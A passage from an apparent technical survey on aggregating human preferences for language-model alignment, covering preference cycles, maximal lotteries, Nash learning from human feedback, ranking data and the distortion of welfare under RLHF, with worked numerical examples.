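A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward that ranks the fourth first correctly identifies the Condorcet winner. Whether such a winner exists matters more. Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

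#### Cycles within one judge

Preference cycles can come from a single judge who contradicts itself or from a group whose members are each consistent, and measurements have to distinguish the two. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured the first in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had an AI judge compare three models' answers, pair by pair, to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

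| Models compared | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All clearly different | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Neighbours in the ranking close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to that rate. Both judges are now old, and the lower rate for the stronger one suggests that current judges may do better, at least when the answers differ clearly in quality. Averaging over the whole set of instructions also helped. Xu and colleagues then found no cycles among the 20 models they compared, although the win rates still didn't fit a single scale and the ranking changed with the choice of baseline model.

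*ELSPR* (2025) treats an AI judge's cycles as errors and removes them from the data used to train judges. This makes sense for a single judge applying a single standard. The same filter would delete real disagreement if applied to a group's majorities, since none of the three annotators above has made a mistake.

#### Cycles across a group

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports majority cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The options are language models, and the "voters" are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. The researchers searched every set of three metrics out of six and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle among any three models. Because each subject had so many chances to count, the figure shows that cycles are easy to find when criteria conflict, but not what share of triples are cyclic. The result also may not carry over to human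 voters.

To measure how often majority cycles occur when people judge chatbot answers, researchers need several votes on all three pairs of the same triple. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as an example of cyclic preferences in real data, but one example doesn't establish a rate. Small samples can also create false cycles. The running example's population has no cycle, but single labels from different people form one 24% of the time, as calculated earlier, and majority votes of five people per pair still do so 22% of the time. A raw count of cycles therefore has to be compared with the number expected by chance. Whether a trained reward model registers a cycle also depends on the features it uses to describe answers.

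### The maximal lottery

When no answer beats all the others, a developer can aim for a distribution over answers instead of a winner. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected margin. Draw one answer from the lottery and another from any rival distribution, and let a random annotator choose between them. The lottery's answer wins at least half the time. Write p(y) for the probability of answer y and m(y, z) for the margin of y over z. The condition is

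Σ p(y) m(y, z) ≥ 0 for every answer z, summing over all answers y

It is enough to check single answers, because the result against a rival distribution is an average of the results against its answers.

For the ten annotators, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. Write a, b and c for the three probabilities. In a three-way cycle the lottery must break even against every answer:

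- Against A: −0.2b + 0.4c = 0, so b = 2c.
- Against B: 0.2a − 0.2c = 0, so a = c.
- Against C: −0.4a + 0.2b = 0, so b = 2a.

The probabilities are therefore 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C. Other methods give different results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda total | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Copeland score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximal lottery | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Borda puts C first, and C also has the most first places, four out of ten. But the lottery favours B, because in a three-way cycle each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the contest between A and C is the most lopsided. C's high average comes from its big win over A. A policy that always gave C would lose to one that always gave B, by 60% to 40%.

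The calculation is the same as finding the best strategy for rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes. Each player picks an answer, and the payoff is the margin. Such a game always has an optimal mixed strategy, and linear programming finds it quickly when someone can list all the answers. The two players' optimal strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

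Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. Otherwise it mixes at least three answers, because with only two, the one that wins their direct contest would do better alone. For the five annotators of the running example, the maximal lottery always picks B.

Maximal lotteries also resist near-duplicates. If annotators treat several paraphrases of C alike, the paraphrases share C's one-quarter probability, and A and B keep theirs. Removing an answer that has zero probability leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that meets the key conditions of Arrow's theorem, adapted to lotteries.

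The lottery's probabilities can still jump when a majority is narrow. If only 50.1% prefer A to B, and the ten annotators' other margins stay the same, the lottery gives A 33%, B 66% and C almost nothing. If one person in 500 then switches from A to B, support for A drops to 49.9%. B becomes the Condorcet winner and gets 100%, so A goes from a third of all answers to none.

### Nash learning from human feedback

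Developers can't list every answer a language model might give, so they can't solve for the lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, looks for it by training. A preference model takes the place of the reward model. It reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Two policies then play against each other, and training looks for

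the p that maximises its lowest possible average of P(y over z), with y drawn from p and z from any opposing policy

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

In practice, both players also pay a KL penalty for moving away from the old model. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyse a simple training loop for this version:

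1. Freeze the current policy and use it as the opponent.
2. Reward each answer by how strongly people prefer it, on average, to the opponent's answers.
3. Find the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty for leaving the old model.
4. Make the new policy the opponent and repeat.

The first opponent is the old model itself, so the first round is ordinary RLHF with a reward averaged over the old model's answers. The cyclic part of people's preferences has no effect until the second round. Koriyama and Liang prove that if the cyclic part is small, most of the learning happens in the first two rounds. This matters for large models because each round is expensive.

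If the reward is the win rate, the loop settles at the same point as penalised training on win rates within sampled groups. The table compares this point with the result of a fixed Bradley–Terry reward for the ten annotators, starting from an old model that gives the three answers equally often.

| β | Fixed reward: A, B, C | Nash learning: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5%, 20%, 75% | 24%, 39%, 37% |
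| 50 | 0%, 0.1%, 99.9% | 22%, 49%, 29% |
| No penalty | 0%, 0%, 100% | 25%, 50%, 25% |

The same β has a stronger effect on log odds than on win rates, so the rows are not directly comparable. The methods differ in the outcome they move toward, which is C alone for the fixed reward and the lottery for Nash learning.

The loop as described settles at that point with β = 10 but overshoots it with β = 50. The earlier update rule, which had no penalty and multiplied each probability by the exponential of five times its win rate, doesn't settle either. Shares that start close to the lottery circle it about once every 18 rounds, and their distance from it roughly triples with each circuit. Using smaller steps together with the penalty prevents this. Koriyama and Liang prove that a suitable step size makes training converge exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on how far preferences depart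 from a simple score.

#### Reported results

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared standard RLHF with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method of the same family, in their colour experiments. On the three-way cycle, the self-play model named each colour about a third of the time. On the running example's preferences, it almost always gave the equivalent of B, while RLHF gave the equivalent of A. When the researchers removed the third colour, the self-play model's choice stayed the same and RLHF switched to the majority's favourite. These results from a real network matched the theory's predictions, but the task had a single fixed prompt and one-word answers.

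Huang and colleagues tested a larger system. Their training method starts with the scalar part of the preference model and gradually adds the cyclic part. Their best model won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with AI judges. They report that it significantly outperformed self-play training with either a Bradley–Terry or a General Preference Model. The preference model and the training schedule both differ from those baselines, so the gain can't be attributed to representing cycles alone.

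Benchmarks of this type can't show whether a policy is close to the equilibrium, because they compare every model with one fixed baseline. If the baseline always gave A, a policy that always gave C would score 70%, and the maximal lottery would score only 50%. A better test would compare the trained policies with one another. Xu and colleagues did this for ordinary model rankings, using round robins and a Bradley–Terry fit, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

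### Objections to the lottery

The lottery protects minorities less than its name suggests. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, and argue that a Condorcet winner rarely exists. That argument depends on the random rankings discussed above. Where there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, even if it wins each contest by only 51% to 49%. In the running example, 40% of people would always get the answer they like least. A cycle doesn't guarantee every group a share either. If a fourth answer joins the cycle of A, B and C, and 40% of people rank it first while the other 60% rank it last, it loses to all three and gets no probability.

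Training also takes more compute. A model that reads two answers at a time needs a separate pass for every pair, as in the round robins described earlier. Vector models such as Huang and colleagues' avoid most of this extra compute because they process each answer once and then combine the vectors. But every approach has to keep generating new opponents as the policy changes.

Randomising may itself be unwelcome. Variety does no harm when people ask for a poem, but two patients who ask the same question about a drug and get different advice because of a lottery are unlikely to accept that the procedure was fair on average. Language models already sample their answers at random, but developers often reduce the randomness in use, and the lottery's guarantee holds only if the deployed model samples from the distribution it learned. For the ten annotators, a model that always gave its most probable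 answer would always give B, which loses to A by 60% to 40%.

Koriyama and Liang raise a more basic doubt. Nash learning optimizes a policy against the worst possible opponent, and they question whether such a pessimistic aim suits a generative model, since a chatbot's users aren't trying to beat it. The best reply is that no alternative policy would win a majority of comparisons against a policy that meets this aim. That is a reason for developers who care about majority approval to want such a policy. Those who care about how much people benefit need a different argument, such as Halpern and colleagues' report that Nash learning also has optimal guarantees on average welfare.

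### Matching the vote shares

Another way to use a distribution is preference matching, which makes the model's probabilities mirror people's choices. If 60% of people prefer y to z, a model that gives only these two answers would give y 60% of the time. By the earlier formula for the best policy, RLHF achieves this if the old model gave both answers equally often and β is 1, because the ratio of their new probabilities then equals the odds that the reward model predicts. With a larger β, or an old model that favoured one answer, the ratio no longer matches the votes.

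*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes a different regularisation term to restore the match. The simplest such term is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across answers. Maximising average reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), regardless of its probability under the old model.

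Matching the reward model does not always mean matching people's preferences. The rewards fitted to the five annotators favour A over B, although the majority prefers B. Xiao and colleagues therefore add group preference matching, which requires fairness between subgroups when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. They show that RLHF satisfies ordinary preference matching but not the group version.

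A simple target that does reflect the groups is to draw an annotator at random and give that person's favourite. The targets then compare as follows:

| Target | Five annotators: A, B, C | Ten annotators: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, β very large | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 0%, 100%, 0% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Matching the fitted reward | 51%, 38%, 11% | 29%, 33%, 38% |
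| Random annotator's favourite | 40%, 60%, 0% | 30%, 30%, 40% |

Matching the split in annotators' votes makes sense only when the split reflects real differences in what people want. If 10% of annotators pick a wrong answer to a sum, a model that matches their votes will make the same mistake 10% of the time.

It also depends on how one counts answers. Suppose the running example had four wordings of C instead of one, all with C's reward. With an entropy bonus, C's total share would rise from 11% to 33%, because each wording gets its own share. Penalizing drift from the old model instead avoids this, because the wordings would split C's old probability, but it brings back the old model's biases. This is a serious obstacle for open-ended text, where one idea can be worded in countless ways.

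### Sets of rewards

Several scores per answer can represent a cycle, which a single score can't. For example, three equally weighted reward functions could rank the answers A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. On each pair in the cycle, two of the three agree with the majority, which reproduces the win rates of 2/3. To reproduce the ten annotators' table, these three functions get a weight of 30% each, and a fourth, which ranks the answers C, B, A, gets 10%.

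*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) makes the proposal, mentioned earlier, to fit a small set of reward functions to the observed win rates. It calls a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that favour one answer equals the share of annotators who do. The method needs no information about who made each choice or which group they belong to. Each function represents a coherent point of view and leads to its own policy.

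The paper proves that, to achieve an average calibration error of ε, the set needs at most a number of functions proportional to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Random sampling gives a sense of why. If k annotators are chosen at random and each one's ranking is used as a reward function, the expected squared gap between their vote share and the population's on any pair is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that bound is 0.01, so the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points.

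A second theorem shows that developers can leave extreme outliers out of the set and still keep it nearly calibrated. This partly addresses the worry that representing everyone means building a policy for the most harmful views. But because dropping a small group's function barely changes the error, developers can't tell from calibration alone whether that group has lost its representation.

Calibration doesn't determine how often the model should give each answer, even if the developer picks one function at random for each conversation. Different rankings can produce the same win rates, as the earlier table with 50% in every cell showed. Two functions with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A can reproduce that table, and the model then never gives B. Two functions with the rankings B, A, C and C, A, B can also reproduce it, but the model then never gives A. The developer would need the annotators'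 full rankings to tell which pair describes them.

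## Full rankings and what pairs leave out

Because different rankings can produce the same win rates, win rates alone can't show which answers people like best, or which answer would make a good compromise. In each of the two populations below, half the people hold each ranking and every pair splits 50–50, but the populations want different things:

| | Rankings | Favourites | Everyone's second choice |
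|---|---|---|---|
| A–C split | A, B, C and C, B, A | A and C | B |
| A–B split | A, C, B and B, C, A | A and B | C |

A developer who wants to avoid giving anyone their last choice should train the model towards B for the A–C split and towards C for the A–B split. If the chatbot can offer two answers side by side, it should offer A and C to the first population and A and B to the second. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and maximal lotteries cannot distinguish the two populations, because these methods use only the win-rate table, which is the same for both.

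Fully describing how a population ranks three answers takes five independent numbers, but the win-rate table has only three. This gap grows very quickly with the number of answers.

### How much of the profile a voting rule needs

In 1977 the mathematician Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they use. His classes match the layers of information in a preference profile:

| Class | What the rule needs | Examples |
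|---|---|---|
| C1 | Only the majority graph | Copeland |
| C2 | The win-rate table | Borda, Kemeny, ranked pairs, maximal lotteries |
| C3 | More than the win-rate table | Plurality, instant runoff |

Plurality counts only the first choice in each ranking. Instant runoff, which Stanford's textbook chapter calls single transferable vote, works in rounds. If no answer has a majority of first choices, the rule eliminates the answer with the fewest and transfers each of its votes to the next remaining answer on that ranking. It repeats this until one answer has a majority.

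Two groups of nine annotators show why both rules belong in C3:

| Ranking | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 3 |

In both groups, C beats A by 5 to 4, C beats B by 6 to 3, and B beats A by 5 to 4. The win-rate tables are therefore identical, and C is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner.

In group 1, plurality chooses A, which has four first places. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has only two. Both of those votes pass to B, which then beats A by 5 to 4. So A, B and C can each win, depending on the rule. In group 2, C has five of the nine first places and wins under every rule. The two groups have the same win-rate table, so no calculation that starts from that table could choose A for group 1 and C for group 2.

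Neither C3 rule is an obviously good reward target. If the pool for group 1 contained two wordings of A, and A's four supporters divided evenly between them, plurality would choose B with three votes. Instant runoff handles near-duplicates better, because eliminating one wording passes its votes to the other, but in group 1 it eliminates C, which a majority prefers to each rival. A stronger reason to keep rankings is that they contain information about compromises and favourites that a win-rate table lacks.

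### Rankings as repeated choices

The usual way to fit a reward to rankings is the Plackett–Luce model. This is the Luce model from the discussion of cycles, in which annotators repeatedly choose from the answers that remain, with each answer's weight equal to the exponential of its reward. For a ranking y₁, y₂, …, y_K, the probability is

P = Π exp( r(y_k) ) / [ exp( r(y_k) ) + … + exp( r(y_K) ) ], multiplying over k from 1 to K

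If the exponentials of the rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Developers can fit this model to whole rankings or only to the first choice in each. The table shows both fits for the five annotators in the running example, alongside the earlier fit to pairs. C's reward is 0 wherever it is finite.

| Data | Reward of A | Reward of B | Highest |
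|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.55 | 1.24 | A |
| Whole rankings | 1.29 | 0.80 | A |
| First choices only | – | 0.41 above A | B |

In the last row, C has no finite reward because nobody ranks it first. When everyone sees the same list, a model fitted to first choices predicts each answer's actual share of those choices, here 40% for A and 60% for B, so it ranks answers in plurality order. Changing the question from "which of these two?" to "which of these three?" therefore replaces the Borda count with plurality.

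A fit to whole rankings uses information that pairs lack. In both groups of nine, a fit to pairs gives A and B equal rewards. A fit to whole rankings puts B ahead of A by 0.16 in group 1, and A ahead of B by 0.21 in group 2. All these fits put C first, except the fit to first choices in group 1.

Plackett–Luce handles near-duplicates badly, as *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a classic example. Suppose passengers can choose a blue bus or either of two equally popular red buses run by different companies, and half prefer red to blue while the other half prefer blue. Every pair of buses splits evenly, so the formula gives each bus a third of the first choices. The red buses together then get two-thirds, even though half of the passengers prefer blue.

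The same thing happens with paraphrases. If two wordings of one answer split its supporters evenly, a rival that ties with each wording head to head gets twice as many first choices as either. A reward fitted to first choices then scores the rival log 2, or about 0.69, higher than each wording.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, but OpenAI fitted the reward model to pairs. The researchers reported that shuffling all the pairs into one pool made the model overfit within a single pass over the data. So they kept the pairs from each ranking together in one training step and averaged the loss over them. Without the averaging, a ranking of nine answers, with its 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

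The overfitting is unsurprising, because pairs from one ranking aren't independent. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so the third pair adds no information. Pairs are correlated even when one doesn't determine the other. If three equally good answers are ranked at random, A beats B half the time and C half the time. If these results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time, but it beats both whenever it ranks first, which is a third of the time.

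When K answers have equal rewards, the number of pairwise wins an answer gets from one ranking has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 comparisons were independent, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The first variance is (K + 1)/3 times the second, so an analyst who treats the pairs from a ranking of nine as independent underestimates the variance of the fitted rewards by a factor of more than three.

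*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting Plackett–Luce to whole rankings with splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry. It assumes that everyone shares one true reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, and that annotators' rankings follow Plackett–Luce. Under these assumptions and some conditions on which answers the data cover, both estimators converge to the true reward, with errors that shrink roughly as √(d/n) for n rankings. Splitting doesn't bias the result, because under Plackett–Luce the chance that one answer ranks above another is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. But fitting whole rankings gives lower variance in large samples.

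For equally good answers, the difference is modest:

| Answers ranked | Pairs | Equivalent number of independent comparisons | Extra variance from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 14% |

A 14% increase in variance is like losing one ranking in eight. Developers can make up for that by collecting more data, and a good reward estimate is not enough by itself anyway. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted reward can fall short by a fixed amount however many comparisons it learns from. To fix this, they propose pessimism, which discounts answers the data cover poorly.

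The loss is modest only because everyone shares one reward. Pairwise win rates then determine the rewards, and the rewards determine the probability of every ranking, so lists give more precision but no new kind of information. Earlier work on finding the best item in a set had found no advantage in showing people larger subsets instead of pairs. *Exploiting Correlation to Achieve Faster Learning Rates in Low-Rank Preference Bandits* (2022) traces this to the assumption that the items' rewards are uncorrelated.

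If people want different things, converting their rankings into pairs discards information that more pairs can't restore. The A–C and A–B splits produce the same pairs no matter how many people vote. Developers still often convert rankings into pairs, according to a 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues.

### What a second answer from the same person adds

A data set doesn't need full rankings to reveal who wants what. Imagine two populations that judge answers by length and tone. In one, half the people want short answers, half want long ones, and nobody cares about tone. In the other, half want a casual tone, half want a formal one, and nobody cares about length. Each annotator answers two questions:

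1. Short and casual, or long and formal?
2. Short and formal, or long and casual?

Both questions split 50–50 in both populations. But people who care about length choose the short answer both times or the long answer both times, while people who care about tone choose one of each. The pooled votes are therefore identical, and the developer can tell the populations apart only if the data set records which votes came from the same person.

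*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this idea. It represents each person by a vector θ of weights on an answer's features, and assumes that the person's utility is the weighted sum of those features. A comparison then depends only on q, the first answer's features minus the second's, and the person prefers the first answer if θ · q is positive.

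Suppose each person answers one question, with q pointing in a random direction. For any one person, average the vector q over all directions, counting it as zero whenever they prefer the second answer. The sideways parts cancel by symmetry, so the result points along θ:

average of q × [1 if θ · q ≥ 0, otherwise 0] = c θ

where c depends only on the number of features. Averaging over people gives c times the average θ. That is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, but it says nothing about how much people differ. If half the population has weights θ and the other half has −θ, every question splits evenly whatever θ is.

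With two questions per person, the developer can average the products of the two directions over people who prefer the first answer both times. This gives c² times the average product of each pair of weights, which shows how widely the weights vary and which ones are correlated. Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of θ. The number of people needed to estimate any particular average of this kind grows only polynomially with the number of features and the accuracy required.

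Knowing the distribution makes new targets possible. Ge and colleagues propose one: average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation across people. If utilities in the A–C split are 1, 0.5 and 0 from first place to last, all three answers average 0.5. The standard deviation is zero for B and 0.5 for A and C, so any penalty on spread makes B the target. In the A–B split, the target is C for the same reason.

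#### One choice among three

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion when each person answers a single question. It also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, but its annotators choose with the random noise of the Plackett–Luce formula. The paper uses the same half-and-half population to prove that one choice per person between two answers can't identify the distribution of weights. One choice among three answers is enough, by an earlier theorem from economics.

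Offering a third answer can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one when pairwise choices can't. Suppose three answers score +1, 0 and −1 on one feature, and half the people give that feature a weight of 3 while the other half give it −3. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about the feature. But when choosing from all three, only 5% of people would pick the middle answer, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

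Halpern and colleagues say that the results of Ge and colleagues and of Chidambaram and colleagues both need two comparisons per annotator, but this is true only of Ge and colleagues' result. Chidambaram and colleagues say that choices between two answers can't provably recover people's preferences from any finite number of observations per user, but their proof covers only one observation per user. Their broader claim seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' theorem, which shows that two observations per user can be enough, at least when everyone's weights have the same overall size.

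For exactly three answers, no model of utility is necessary. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use the identity

share ranking A, C, B = share preferring C to B − share choosing C from all three

Everyone who prefers C to B either ranks C first or ranks A, C, B, so subtracting the share who rank C first from the share who prefer C to B gives the share who rank A, C, B. This correctly gives 6/9 − 2/9 = 4/9 in group 1 of the nine annotators and 6/9 − 5/9 = 1/9 in group 2. Repeating the calculation for each ranking recovers the whole profile, and different people can answer the pairwise and first-choice questions. With four answers, a profile takes 23 numbers, but pairs and triples supply at most 14, so developers need assumptions about how utilities vary.

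Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that people's utilities for n answers follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean for each answer and a correlation for each pair. A positive correlation means that people who like one answer more than average tend to like the other more too, so a developer can predict one taste from another. They prove that pairwise choices always leave infinitely many such distributions possible, while best-of-three choices leave only one. They report better personalisation in tests on several real data sets.

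#### The conditions

| Result | What each person provides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Two comparisons | Utility is a weighted sum of known features; everyone's weights have the same overall size; developers can ask about any direction |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice among three | Utility is a weighted sum of known features; choices have Plackett–Luce noise; the questions vary enough |
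| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | Choices among three answers | Utilities are jointly normal; no difference between answers is worth the same to everybody |

All three results assume an unlimited number of people. About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, so even a perfect analysis of their labels would have described only their preferences.

The other conditions are demanding too. Asking about any direction requires being able to produce, for example, two answers that differ only in tone. Exact duplicates break the condition on normal utilities, because nobody values one over the other, and near-duplicates come close to breaking it. A normal distribution also has a single peak, so it poorly describes a population with two opposed camps. Giving everyone's weights the same size assumes that nobody cares more than anybody else. That assumption lets Ge and colleagues find the best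 average from one vote each. By contrast, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which also makes average reward the target for a single policy, finds that reaching it requires additional information about annotators, though even minimal information helps.

#### Training on types of annotator

Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, looks for a small number of annotator types without being told who belongs to which. It starts with one copy of the language model per type and repeats two steps:

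1. For each annotator, estimate the probability of each type from how well that type's model predicts all of the annotator's choices.
2. Train each model on all the choices, weighting each annotator's by the probability that they belong to its type, and update the estimated size of each type.

The method accepts choices among several answers as well as pairs, but the data must show which choices came from the same person. A second algorithm, designed to minimise the largest regret, then combines the models into one policy. The largest regret is the most that any type loses compared with having its own model. This aggregation rule differs from any based on win rates, and it protects a small type as much as a large one. Like the cautious ranking described earlier, it can therefore let a tiny group with extreme tastes sway the result.

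### What rankings cost

Ranking a list takes longer than judging a pair, though perhaps not by as much as the number of pairs in the list suggests. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) notes that a sorting method such as merge sort can recover a ranking of m options with a number of comparisons proportional to m log m. Nine answers need at most 19 well-chosen comparisons, rather than all 36. By the earlier calculation, splitting that ranking into pairs gives about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. The annotator may therefore make more comparisons to give the same information, but reads only nine answers instead of 22. When the answers are long, reading probably takes most of the time, which would make ranking faster.

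*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) reports that when preferences can take any form, a vote sometimes requires almost as many questions per person as a full ranking. Fewer are enough when preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line and people like an option less the further it is from their ideal on either side. The number of comparisons then grows only in proportion to the number of options if the developer knows their order, and only with the logarithm of that number if the developer knows their exact positions and these determine people's preferences. Preferences about answer length might be single-peaked, but preferences between answers that differ in several ways usually won't be.

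The lower ranks may also be less reliable. Annotators have a reason to think about which answer is best, but much less reason to care which of two bad answers is worse. Plackett–Luce assumes that they choose just as carefully at every step. Splitting a ranking of nine answers into pairs doesn't avoid the problem, because 15 of the pairs lie entirely within the bottom six, while only 8 include the top answer. A developer can test for this by fitting one reward to the top choices and another to the lower ones. If people judge both equally carefully and by the same standard, the two fits should give the same gaps between answers' rewards. If the lower choices are noisier, their gaps will be smaller, and it may be better to ask only for the best two or three answers.

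Forced orderings can also make indifference look like disagreement. People who find two answers equally good but have to pick one may choose at random, which produces the same 50–50 split as two equal camps that disagree strongly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, judgements that a forced choice has hidden, or both. Full rankings can make the problem worse, because an annotator who sees three levels of quality among nine answers has to invent an order within each level.

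Letting annotators record ties is a cheap partial remedy. InstructGPT's researchers dropped ties before training, but later methods use them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces Bradley–Terry with the Davidson model, which adds a third outcome. If two answers have strengths v and w, the exponentials of their rewards, the chance of a tie is

ν √(vw) / ( v + w + ν √(vw) )

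where ν is a constant that controls how common ties are. Ties are most likely when the strengths are equal, so each recorded tie pulls the two rewards together. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also extend Bradley–Terry to ties, arguing that the standard model struggles when labels are noisy and ties are frequent. With a tie button, an indifferent population would mostly press it and a divided one wouldn't, so the developer could tell the two apart from single comparisons. The button would not help with the A–C and A–B splits, where everyone has a definite order and nobody would press it.

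## Strength of preference and the welfare that votes cannot show

A tie button doesn't record how much people care when they do have a preference. In the running example, B beats A by 60% to 40%. Measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the three annotators who prefer B do so by only 0.1, while the two who prefer A do so by 0.9. Over the five annotators, A's average utility is then higher by

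(2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.3

This is the strong-minority case. In the strong-majority case, three people prefer B by 0.9, two prefer A by 0.1, and B is better by 0.5 on average. The votes are the same in both cases. A developer who wants to maximise welfare, here meaning average utility, should train the model towards A in the strong-minority case and towards B in the strong-majority case, but can't tell from the votes which case applies.

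### What noisy choices reveal

The votes match exactly only if everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Real people slip, and they slip more often when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their model by giving each person a separate Bradley–Terry formula. A person with utilities u chooses y over z with probability

σ( η × (u(y) − u(z)) )

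where η measures how sharply choices follow utility. As an illustration, they suppose that someone offered the best possible answer and the worst possible one picks the worst 1% of the time. That makes η equal to log 99, or about 4.6.

At this value, a person who prefers an answer by 0.1 picks it 61% of the time, and a person who prefers it by 0.9 picks it 98% of the time. A wins 63% of the votes in the strong-minority case, and B wins 75% in the strong-majority case. The better answer wins both times because annotators with weak preferences often pick the answer they like less, so the vote shares reflect strength of preference. The effect fades as people choose more consistently. Once η exceeds about 16, B wins the strong-minority case too, and its share rises back towards 60%.

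Even at 4.6, the votes don't reveal average utility exactly, because the logistic curve flattens. A preference of 0.9 is nine times as strong as one of 0.1, but it moves the chance of a vote only about four times as far from 50%. If the curve were a straight line, a win rate would equal one half plus a constant times the average difference in utility, and enough votes would pin that average down. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other curve, two populations can produce the same win rate and differ in welfare, even when there are only two answers. With η at 4.6, for instance, all of these populations give B 60% of the votes:

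| Population | B's lead in average utility |
|---|---|
| 20% prefer B by 1, the rest are indifferent | 0.20 |
| Everyone prefers B by 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 75% prefer B by 0.3, 25% prefer A by 1 | −0.03 |

One vote each from many anonymous people gives only the average of their choice probabilities, however many people vote. If a developer could ask the same person about the same pairs many times, a Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities, up to a constant.

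### Distortion

Since exact recovery is impossible, it makes sense to ask how much welfare a method can lose. Distortion is the worst-case ratio

(average utility of the best policy) / (average utility of the method's policy)

taken over every population that the assumptions allow. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that in some population the method delivers a third of the welfare it could have.

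Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same η, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that both answers in a pair come independently from the same comparison distribution. Their bounds use the quantity

κ = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Without a KL penalty, they prove the following:

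- Maximal lotteries, the distributions over answers that no rival beats in expected margin, have a distortion of exactly κ.
- A Bradley–Terry reward, which then puts all the probability on the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most κ². For large η, its distortion is at least about η.
- If each person gives a single comparison, no method at all can guarantee better than κ when there are many answers.

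The last limit still holds when each person gives several comparisons, for any method that assigns no more than an equal share of the probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

Evaluating the formulas shows how the gap between the methods grows:

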